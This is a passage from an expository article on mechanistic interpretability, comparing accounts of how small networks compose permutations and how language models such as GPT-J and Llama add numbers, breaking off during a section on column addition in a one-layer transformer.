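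The main change is to Model B's second score, which was "supported" on the 2023 evidence. The closest match to a clock is now a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side, a design that Zhong and colleagues did not use as their example of a clock. The network's first layer keeps the two positions separate instead of averaging them, and its output scores depend little on the distance between the inputs.

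## Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition combines turns of a clock's hand, and similar rules combine other moves, such as flips of a polygon or shuffles of a list. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the clock account to all such tasks, proposing that networks store each move as a matrix, multiply two matrices to combine the moves, and read the answer from the product. Within a year, another team trained networks on the same task and concluded that the networks use a different method.

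### Re-ordering three objects

There are six ways to re-order the list ABC, including the one that changes nothing. Doing two of these re-orderings, or permutations, in a row has the same effect as one of the six, and each can be undone by one of the six. Mathematicians call a collection of moves with these properties a group. This group is S₃, and S₅ is the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. The twelve whole-hour turns of a clock's hour hand also form a group.

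Let *s* be the move that swaps the first two objects, and let *r* be the move that shifts every object one place to the right and brings the last one to the front. Doing *r* and then *s* turns ABC into CAB and then into ACB. Doing *s* and then *r* gives BAC and then CBA. So the order matters, unlike in addition. The notation *sr* means *r* followed by *s*. The network receives two moves, *a* and *b*, and is trained to output *ab*.

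A matrix representation assigns each move a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two moves' tables gives the table for their combination. For permutations, we can put a 1 in row *j*, column *i* if the move takes the object in place *i* to place *j*, and a 0 everywhere else.

| | *s* | *r* | *sr* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

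Multiplying the matrix for *s* by the matrix for *r* gives the matrix for *sr*, the permutation that leaves A in place and swaps B and C.

A coset is a set of moves that share a property. Two of the six moves leave C in third place: *s* and the move that changes nothing. These two moves form a smaller group, called a subgroup. Following each with *r* gives the two moves that put C first, which turn ABC into CAB and CBA. This pair is a coset of the subgroup. The subgroup has three cosets, one for each place C can end up. On a clock, the cosets were equally spaced sets such as 1, 4, 7 and 10.

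### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues describe an algorithm with three steps, writing ρ(*a*) for the matrix of *a*.

1. The embeddings turn the inputs into the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*).
3. For each candidate *c*, the output weights compute the logit tr(ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(*abc*⁻¹)).

Here *c*⁻¹ is the move that undoes *c*, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, *abc*⁻¹ changes nothing, so its matrix has a 1 in every diagonal position and the largest possible trace.

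The Clock algorithm is a special case. The matrix for a turn of the hand is a two-by-two rotation matrix, and the trace in step 3 equals 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the Clock's logit. Each frequency gives a different representation of the same group.

A group has a limited number of basic representations, called irreducible, that combine to form all the others. The three-by-three matrices above are not irreducible, because re-ordering three numbers never changes their sum. Removing that constant part leaves two-by-two matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle. For S₅, the same step gives four-by-four matrices called the standard representation. S₅ also has a sign representation, which assigns 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.

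Chughtai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network with 128 neurons trained on S₅. Its logits correlated at 0.77 with the traces of the standard representation, 0.51 with those of the sign representation, and zero with those of the other representations they tested. The two sets of traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using them in place of the real logits cut the loss by 70%. The same two representations explained almost all the variance in the embeddings and 94% of the variance in the output weights.

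Of the 128 neurons, 119 used the standard representation, 7 used the sign representation and 2 were never active. The product ρ(*ab*) explained only 11% of the variance in the standard neurons' activity, while ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) separately explained 77%. However, the network's answer depended on the product. Deleting the standard representation's product raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, above the 4.79 that results from giving every answer equal probability, while deleting the separate matrices made no difference. The researchers could also recover the four-by-four matrices for *ab* almost exactly from the neurons' activity.

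They found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups and concluded that all of them use the algorithm, although the choice of representations varies from run to run. But as in the original clock study, they measured the inputs and outputs of the multiplication. They worked out how the neurons multiply only for one-by-one matrices, which are single numbers.

### Checking cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same network design for S₅ and S₆. They found that each input's contribution to a neuron before ReLU takes only a few distinct values. Permutations in the same coset of some subgroup almost always contribute the same value.

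A version with three objects shows how a network could use this. Suppose a neuron has to detect whether C ends up in second place. Move *b* acts first and takes C to some place, and *a* then takes whatever is in that place somewhere else. The neuron gets one number from each move:

| Place | Contribution of *b* if it puts C there | Contribution of *a* if it moves the object there to second place |
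|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 |

The total is 0 exactly when the two places match, meaning C ends up second. For *sr*, the move *r* puts C first and *s* moves the first object to second place, so the total is −2 + 2 = 0 and the neuron does not fire. For *ss*, C remains third after the first swap, so the total is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron fires, and its output weights raise the scores of all candidates that do not put C second. ReLU turns negative totals into 0, so another neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. With such neurons for every combination of object and place, of which there are 25 for five objects, every answer except the right one is ruled out.

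To measure the pattern, Stander and colleagues added up the variance of a neuron's values within each coset and divided it by the variance over all permutations. They did this for every subgroup of S₅ (156) and S₆ (1,455). Across 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆, more than 99.2% of neurons had a ratio below 1 for some subgroup. In the median S₅ network, 104 of the 128 neurons had a ratio below 10⁻⁵. Removing every neuron above that threshold left at least three quarters of the S₅ networks with perfect accuracy.

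### Why the matrix tests also passed

A network that checks cosets would pass most of the tests for matrix multiplication. The three-object example shows why. If *a* = *s* and *b* = *r*, the right answer turns ABC into ACB. The three-by-three matrices give the following traces for the candidates.

| Candidate's result | Trace | Objects in the same place as in ACB |
|---|---|---|
| ACB | 3 | A, B and C |
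| ABC | 1 | A |
| CAB | 1 | B |
| BCA | 1 | C |
| BAC | 0 | None |
| CBA | 0 | None |

The trace is the number of objects that the candidate puts in the right place. The permutations that move a given object to a given place form a coset, so the trace is also the number of these cosets that contain both the candidate and the right answer. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between shared cosets and traces. The correlation with the logits therefore can't show whether a network multiplies matrices or counts cosets.

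Recovering the matrix for *ab* from the neurons doesn't show which account is correct either. An entry in a permutation matrix is 1 if the permutation puts a particular object in a particular place, so neurons that record coset membership contain the matrix's entries in another form. Deleting the matrix for *ab* also deletes this information, so under both accounts the network should then fail.

The accounts differ in the steps they propose. For each possible intermediate place, matrix multiplication multiplies an entry for *a* by an entry for *b*, and then it adds up the products. The coset neuron adds two numbers and detects whether they cancel. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They also pointed out that the matrix account doesn't explain why neurons have the same value throughout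 a coset.

### Interventions that could not tell them apart

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account by changing the networks. For example, the account predicts that reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions should do no harm, because two numbers that cancel still cancel when both change sign, but that reversing only one should ruin the answer. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron could then detect both positive and negative totals. These predictions were all correct. The absolute value reduced the loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, which the researchers considered a strange property that the matrix account does not predict.

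In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross published *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, in which they repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group has no subgroups except itself and {0}, so these networks can't be using the coset method.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
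|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 50% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both sets of networks. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results only weakly supported it. The absolute value helps for a more general reason, which also appeared in the comparison with numerical integration. When the network adds up its neurons, only the absolute-value half of ReLU remains.

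### Moving the corners of a triangle

Wu and colleagues argued that both accounts were incomplete. The matrix account doesn't explain how the network does the multiplication. The coset account requires a neuron's inputs to cancel when the answer is in a certain coset, but many sets of values meet this requirement, and some would nearly cancel for other answers too. It also explains little about the output weights and doesn't cover the constant that the network adds to each logit, which was large in practice.

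Their own account combines matrices with a finite set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. In the case of S₃, these vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, because each two-by-two matrix moves corners to corners. For the standard representation of S₅, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of corners, *u* and *v*, and together these neurons give candidate *c* the score

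−Σ (*u* · ρ(*g*)*v*) ReLU(*d* · *u* − *d* · *v*), where *g* = *a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹.

The sum runs over all pairs of corners, the dots denote dot products, which measure how well two vectors align, and *d* is a fixed direction shared by all the neurons. The move *g* changes nothing only if *c* = *ab*.

In the triangle, *u* · ρ(*g*)*v* is 1 if *g* takes corner *v* to corner *u*, and −½ otherwise. The minus sign in front of the sum makes each 1 a penalty. For the right answer, *g* leaves every corner in place, so the penalties fall only on pairs with *u* = *v*, where the ReLU term is 0. A wrong answer moves at least two corners and receives a nonzero penalty. If *d* · *u* is 1, 0 and −1 for the three corners, the right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1.

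This account explains why the neurons show both patterns. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they use a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other, since a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations, and the trace of a single representation generally isn't constant on cosets.

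It also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found in 2023 that networks learn the standard representation more often than another one that multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. They had expected the choice to be arbitrary because both representations use four-by-four matrices and so have the same dimension. But the smallest set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other, so the network needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The size of the smallest set correctly predicts how often networks learn each representation of S₅, whereas dimension does not.

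### Turning the explanations into proofs

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations with compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than running every input. They built an idealized network from each explanation and calculated the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others. They also bounded how much the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than that bound, the real network must be right.

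In their account, the score depends only on *g*, so one problem gives the lead for all 14,400. Across 100 networks trained on S₅, this proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The 0.75 seconds doesn't include working out which corners each neuron uses.

The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The average guarantee was 50.4%, because most networks got either a high guarantee or none. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, including those the researchers trained without the added constants to make the proof easier. They describe no separate proof for the matrix account, which does not specify how the neurons multiply.

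The coset result shows that the account leaves too much open to guarantee the answers, but not that its observations are wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also found 45 networks that did not fit their own account, in which either *d* varied between neurons or some pairs of corners were missing. Like all the networks they examined, these 45 used single representations and were constant on cosets. They would therefore have passed the main observational tests for both earlier accounts, although nobody could fully explain how they worked.

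Correlations and ablations can't distinguish between two accounts when the mathematics implies the same result for both. It helped instead to examine cases where one account should fail, such as a prime modulus, which has no useful cosets, or two representations of equal dimension that need different numbers of neurons.

### Other groups

The account based on corners fits fewer networks for some other groups. It did not fit 48 of 100 networks trained on S₄, or 78 of 100 trained on A₅, the permutations of five objects that use an even number of swaps. Wu and colleagues noticed that pairs of corners were more often missing for groups that need a large set of vectors relative to their size.

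Dihedral groups are closer to clock arithmetic because they combine the turns of a regular polygon with its reflections. Chughtai and colleagues included the groups for polygons with 59 and 61 sides. In the networks without attention, the matrices explained over 99% of the variance in the embeddings, and the product explained about 12% of the variance in the neurons' activity, much as it did for S₅. This supports the claim that the networks use the representations, but for the same reason as before, it doesn't settle whether they multiply the matrices. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) instead starts with networks trained only to combine elements of permutation and dihedral groups, and tries to recover group-theoretic concepts from them.

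McCracken and colleagues take the coset findings to refute the claim that all these networks multiply matrices. They propose that the tasks have cosets in common, counting the approximate cosets they found in modular addition. Their refutation is too strong if it means that the matrices are irrelevant, because the neurons in Wu's networks used single representations as well as cosets.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also supports a role for the matrices. It proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, possibly along with its mirror-image partner. The neuron's weights for each input and for the output then each correspond to a matrix built from just two vectors. The output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices, which generalizes the rule that phases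 add in modular addition. Wu and colleagues had observed the same relation in trained networks. But the theorem doesn't show that the vectors form a finite set of corners, so it doesn't explain the cosets. It also assumes that the network uses a square activation instead of ReLU, trains on every problem and starts with very small logits.

The same study found that networks trained on S₄ learned higher-dimensional representations more often, because random starting weights contain more of them. By contrast, none of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S₅ learned the representation with the highest dimension. The training methods differ in several ways, so which representations a network learns may depend on more than the group.

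*Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) points out that all these studies used finite groups with well-known solutions. It studies an infinite group instead, where nobody could test a network on every problem, although mathematicians have an algorithm for the task.

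## Two-digit addition in language models: a clock or a collection of rules

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition or permutations, a language model picks up addition while learning to continue text. Two studies of how language models add small numbers reached conclusions that seem incompatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that the models run the Clock algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that the models use no single algorithm, but a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules held by separate neurons. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents the two findings as opposing views.

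Both teams examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which have about 6 and 7 billion weights. Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined Llama-3.1-8B, while Nikankin and colleagues added the closely related Llama-3-8B and the larger Llama-3-70B. In all of these models, a small number such as 59 is a single token, the unit into which a language model divides text, so each such number has its own embedding, as in the modular networks.

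### Waves without a modulus

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed evidence that language models use circles to add, even though ordinary addition has no wraparound, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They gave GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. A Fourier analysis of the scores that each layer contributes to the candidate answers then found both slow and fast waves. The slow waves raise the scores of all numbers of roughly the right size, and the fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers with the right remainder.

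To test this division of labour, they filtered out one kind of wave at a time. Without the slow waves in the MLP layers, accuracy fell to 36%, and the wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the fast waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Removing the slow waves from the attention layers or the fast waves from the MLP layers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

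The fast waves came from the model's earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design on addition alone, it developed no fast waves, reached 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained this way reached only 54%, but it reached 100% when it started with number embeddings from a model trained on text. In the discussion of the modulo-113 network, Rohin Shah had guessed that a network trained on ordinary addition would add magnitudes. His guess fits the networks trained from scratch but not the ones first trained on text.

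### How common the waves are, and what they prove

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports strong waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model examined, including non-transformer models and word embeddings from the 2010s. The same waves appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A wave in the embeddings may therefore reflect only how often people write round numbers.

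A stricter test is whether a simple classifier can predict a number's remainder from its embedding. Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same text and scored classifiers on each network's embeddings, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect. For remainders modulo 10, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. It scored about 0 on those of an LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, although the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

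For example, suppose a network stores each number as its last digit plus *B* times its tens digit. With *B* = 0.01, 36 is stored as 6.03 and 45 as 5.04, so the last digit is easy to read. With *B* = 1, both are stored as 9, so the last digit can't be recovered. The wave of period 10 is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on the average position of the numbers that share a last digit. Fu and colleagues proved more generally that no linear classifier can recover the remainder without the wave, but that the wave can be arbitrarily strong while the classifier does barely better than chance.

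They also criticised earlier studies, including those of Nanda and Zhou, for inferring modular structure from such spectra. The criticism is fair for the spectral evidence but not for either study as a whole, because both teams also removed the waves and found that performance collapsed. Large models pass Fu's classifier test almost perfectly for 2, 5 and 10, but the test is a probe, so it can't show whether the models use those remainders to add.

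The periods seem to come from decimal notation. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, and the embeddings reliably encoded remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Splitting the numbers this way makes each token of the answer a sum modulo 1,000, although ordinary addition has no modulus. In base 15, the remainders were modulo 3, 5 and 15. When each number and each sum fitted in one token, the embeddings varied with the training method and the random start, and the remainders could not be read from them.

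### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave their three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for the numbers contained waves of period 2, 5 and 10, but their first principal component also rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two findings in one formula:

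helix(*a*) = *C* × (*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), …, cos(2π*a*/*T*₄), sin(2π*a*/*T*₄)),

with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C*, which they fitted by linear regression, places these nine quantities in the model's much longer vector. With a single circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix, the shape of a coiled spring, on which a number climbs as it goes round. The models' version has four circles that share one line. The choice of 100 rests partly on an assumption. The data contained several slow waves, and Kantamneni and Tegmark picked this one because it was strong and because people count in tens.

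Here is how the parts would handle 36 + 59, leaving out full turns.

| Part | 36 | 59 | Combined | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| Circle of period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| Circle of period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| Circle of period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | Numbers close to 95 |

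In principle, the circle of period 100 and a rough estimate of the sum's size are enough to identify the answer. But as in the modular networks, a single circle separates neighbouring answers too weakly. The cosine for 94 is only 0.002 below the cosine for 95. The circles with shorter periods widen the gap. If the four circles count equally, 95 scores 4, while 94 and 96 score 1.12. The next-highest scores below 195 are 3.81, for 85 and 105, which match 95 on three of the four circles. The number 195 matches on all four, so something else has to exclude it. The line could do this, as could a wave with a longer period, since many of GPT-J's neurons raise and lower the scores of candidate answers with a period of 200.

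GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but these errors were no more common in sums that require a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the final step, where the scores repeat every ten numbers and are slightly higher for smaller answers. Zhou and colleagues had seen similar errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals they could not inspect. In their tests, every wrong answer from these models was off by a multiple of 10.

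Using only a number's position on a line would make addition less accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers by adding their positions along it. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the vectors, but for answers up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

### Replacing a number with the formula

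Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the helix by patching it in. When the model is solving 20 + 59, for example, they replace its vector for 20 with the fitted helix(36) and measure the rise in the logit for 95, which is 36 + 59. Patching in the real vector for 36 shows how large an effect is possible. The baselines are the vector's first nine principal components and a nine-term polynomial in *a*. The table gives the average rise in the logit at each method's best layer in GPT-J.

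| Task | Real vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of *a* modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the real vector's effect. Without the line it still achieved 82%, so most of the effect came from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just any data. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also beat the principal components on the other 20%.

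In the last three tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components, and for division it does no better than a polynomial. Even *x* − *a* = 0, where the model only has to repeat *a*, requires something the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the models' representations of numbers probably have further structure, and they limit their claim to addition.

### The step nobody isolated

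GPT-J computes the sum at the last token of the prompt, the equals sign. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to that token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for *a* + *b*, and the MLPs from layer 19 onwards turn it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the nine-term helix(*a* + *b*) reproduces the effect of the real vector better than 27 principal components do.

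Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this to 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the model's total. With all the other neurons fixed at their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems. They described each neuron's input as a sum of straight lines and waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance with the real ones. The missing quarter could come from noise in the fits or from a part of the method that waves don't describe.

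Kantamneni and Tegmark also admit that they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. They suppose that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the Clock. The evidence for the modulo-113 network was also weakest at this step. Finding a helix for *a* + *b* doesn't show whether they are right, since a Pizza network also reaches the summed angle after averaging its inputs. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly read separate waves in *a* and *b*, much like the simple neurons of the modular networks. In those networks, the phases of the two waves determined whether a network averaged. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted phases too, but used them to reproduce the neurons and not to tell a Clock from a Pizza.

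The evidence is weaker still for Llama. A helix fits its representations of numbers well, but helix(*a* + *b*) has less effect at the last token than in the other two models. Unlike in GPT-J, each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two signals. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, which is in tension with their conclusion that all three models use the Clock.

Even in GPT-J, the method is only partly a clock. Its dials have equal steps, but their periods come from decimal notation rather than a modulus. On most dials, many numbers share a position; for example, 5, 15 and 95 are the same point on the dial of period 10. That dial can give only the last digit, so the claim that one hand is enough does not hold here. The line has no counterpart on a clock. The idea that the model adds angles remains a plausible guess. Neither team measured whether the distance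 between the inputs affects the score, which was the difference that best distinguished the Clock from the Pizza.

### A collection of rules

Nikankin and colleagues started from the model's components rather than from how it represents numbers. They used all four arithmetic operations on numbers up to 300 and kept only the problems the model solved. By patching one component at a time in Llama-3-8B, they found a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on these problems. The addition circuit contains six attention heads, which carry the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLP layers.

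The circuit's faithfulness is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average. This ratio is rescaled so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component fixed scores 0. The circuit averaged 0.96 over the four operations. This is not the share of problems it solves, because the ratio can be high even when the circuit gives the wrong answer. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio before rescaling is 0.95.

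High faithfulness required only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the later MLP layers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons is active and sorted the recognisable patterns they saw into types. The examples in the last column are rules that 36 + 59 would satisfy.

| Type of rule | The neuron is active when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An input or the answer lies in an interval | The answer is between 90 and 120 |
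| Remainder | An input or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The first number is even |
| Pattern | Certain digits of an input or the answer match | The answer ends in 5 |
| Identical inputs | The two numbers are equal | None (36 + 36 would qualify) |

Another type, used only for division, consists of neurons that favour a few unrelated answers. Some rules act directly on the answer. For example, one neuron in Llama activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to one input and pass information to later layers. No single rule identifies the answer, but each adds a little to the right answer's logit, and together they make it the highest.

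The researchers labeled neurons automatically by comparing the problems that satisfy a rule with an equal number of problems on which the neuron is most active. If at least 60% of the two lists matched, the neuron got that rule's label. This gave at least one label to 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same labels to neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for sums in symbols, in computer code and in word problems. When the model solved a sum in code or words but failed it in symbols, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one fixed more than 97% of the failures. The labels were less stable across formats than the neurons, and only 54% of the addition neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three.

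For sums written in symbols, 1,813 of their labels describe the answer and only 406 describe a single input. But for 36 + 59, a neuron can be active because the answer ends in 5 only if the neuron itself, or something before it, has combined the 6 and the 9. The label "answer ends in 5" gives the result of that step without explaining how it happens. The rules therefore leave out the same step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

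### Removing the rules

If the labels are right, switching off a rule's neurons should mainly harm accuracy on problems that satisfy the rule. Nikankin and colleagues tested this one rule at a time. On problems that satisfied the rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and for most rules it fell by less on other problems. They say the damage was limited because other rules still support the answer and many neurons don't respond to some of the problems their label covers.

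In a second experiment, the researchers identified which rules each sum satisfies and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated labels. In Pythia, switching off 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. The rules seem to have built up gradually, without replacing an earlier method as the circles did in the modulo-113 network.

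The researchers compared 50 problems that Llama solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong matched slightly more neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer less support in total. Errors thus seem to come from weak rules rather than a lack of them, though the difference in support was small.

Such failures are weak evidence against the clock, though Nikankin and colleagues contrast them with the robustness of a genuine algorithm. A clock built from imprecise parts also makes mistakes, and GPT-J's answers are often off by 10, as one would expect from such a clock.

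### One neuron with two labels

Much of the disagreement disappears at the level of a single neuron. Take a neuron whose activity follows a wave of period 10 in the sum and peaks at sums ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of a circle. In the rule test, a tenth of all last digits satisfy "answer ends in 5", and the tenth of problems on which this neuron is most active are exactly those. The match is 100%, so it also counts as a perfect rule. (Nikankin and colleagues file this under patterns, not remainders.)

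The same happens with slower waves. A neuron whose activity follows a wave of period 100 that peaks between 64 and 65 is most active for answers from 60 to 69 and from 160 to 169, so it gets the label "tens digit is 6". The rule test uses only each neuron's highest activity and ignores how the activity falls off on either side, which is where a wave and a rule differ. The 91% would therefore be just as high if every neuron were part of a clock.

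The reverse is not true. If a neuron followed a strict rule and was equally active for all sums ending in 5 and silent for the rest, waves of period 10, 5 and 2 could explain only about 56% of the variance in its activity. Such a sharp pattern also needs waves of period 3.3 and 2.5, so the helix formula is the more restrictive description. Zhou and colleagues did find a wave of period 2.5 in several models, which hints that some of the patterns are sharper than the helix allows.

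Neurons that look like separate rules are also consistent with a clock. Most neurons in the modulo-113 network respond to their own region of one circle, and a researcher could label each with a rule, even though the clock describes what they compute together.

### Where the predictions differ

The two accounts still differ on how a neuron's activity falls off from its peak. If the neuron that peaks at 5 belongs to a circle, both its activity and its output weights follow the wave of period 10. When it is removed, correct answers ending in 4 or 6 should then lose about 65% as much support as those ending in 5, and those ending in 3 or 7 about 10% as much. Under a strict rule, answers ending in 3, 4, 6 or 7 should lose no support. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues come close to testing this, but they pool near misses with all the other problems that don't satisfy a rule.

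Another test would be to shift 36 halfway towards 37 on the circle of period 10. If the model adds angles, the result should also shift by half a step, whatever the second number is. There would be no reason to expect this if the model used independent rules for "ends in 6" and "ends in 7". Kantamneni and Tegmark checked something similar for the inputs, but not for the sum. They fitted a circle of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, and the missing numbers landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

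The rules predict neurons that don't fit the helix. One of Llama's subtraction neurons is active when the answer is a multiple of 8, which is not one of the helix's four periods. A neuron that is active only for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't fit a single wave of period 100, because the wave would make it active between 50 and 80 too. If such neurons matter for addition, they should account for part of the quarter of performance that the wave formulas lose, but neither team checked this.

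The published results are also harder to compare than the shared list of models suggests. Kantamneni and Tegmark did their neuron analysis in GPT-J, where the clock fits best, while Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on Llama, so both groups may have described their main model correctly. GPT-J got 80.5% of its additions right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study but only 23% in the other, which used larger numbers and gave no instructions in the prompt.

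The closest thing to a joint test supports a combination of the two accounts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups by period, each writing to the circle for its own period. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for separate digits of the answer, and presents them as evidence that models add by more than heuristics. Neurons that divide the work this way are organized, even if each one can also be described as a rule. The evidence for circles in these models is therefore good, and labeling neurons as rules cannot show that the models have no algorithm. The evidence does not yet establish that the algorithm is a Clock, because no one has shown how the models combine the two angles into one.

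## Column addition and what a model says it did

Most people learn to add 36 and 59 in columns. They add the units, 6 + 9 = 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. They then add the tens and the carry, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. If a network adds this way, three things must be true of its computation.

1. The columns are separate. Each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in its column and the incoming carry.
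2. The work goes from right to left, because the leftmost column has to wait for the carries from all the others.
3. Each column passes a carry of 0 or 1 to the next. Changing a carry from 0 to 1 partway through should raise the next digit by 1 and leave the digits to its right alone.

### A network that checks two columns

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. There are 10 billion such problems and the network was trained on about 1.8 million, so it could not have memorised the answers. Each digit is a separate token, and the network writes the answer from left to right, so it has to produce the leading digit before the units digit, where a pupil would start.

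Quirke and Barez divide addition into small tasks for each column. Base Add finds the last digit of the column's sum, so 8 + 7 gives 5. Make Carry 1 checks whether the sum is 10 or more. Make Sum 9 checks whether the sum is exactly 9, in which case the column carries a 1 only if it receives one.

To find the thousands digit, for example, one head does Base Add on the thousands, another checks whether the hundreds make a carry or add up to 9, and the third checks whether the tens make a carry. The MLP layer then turns the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations into a digit, although Quirke and Barez did not test this step.

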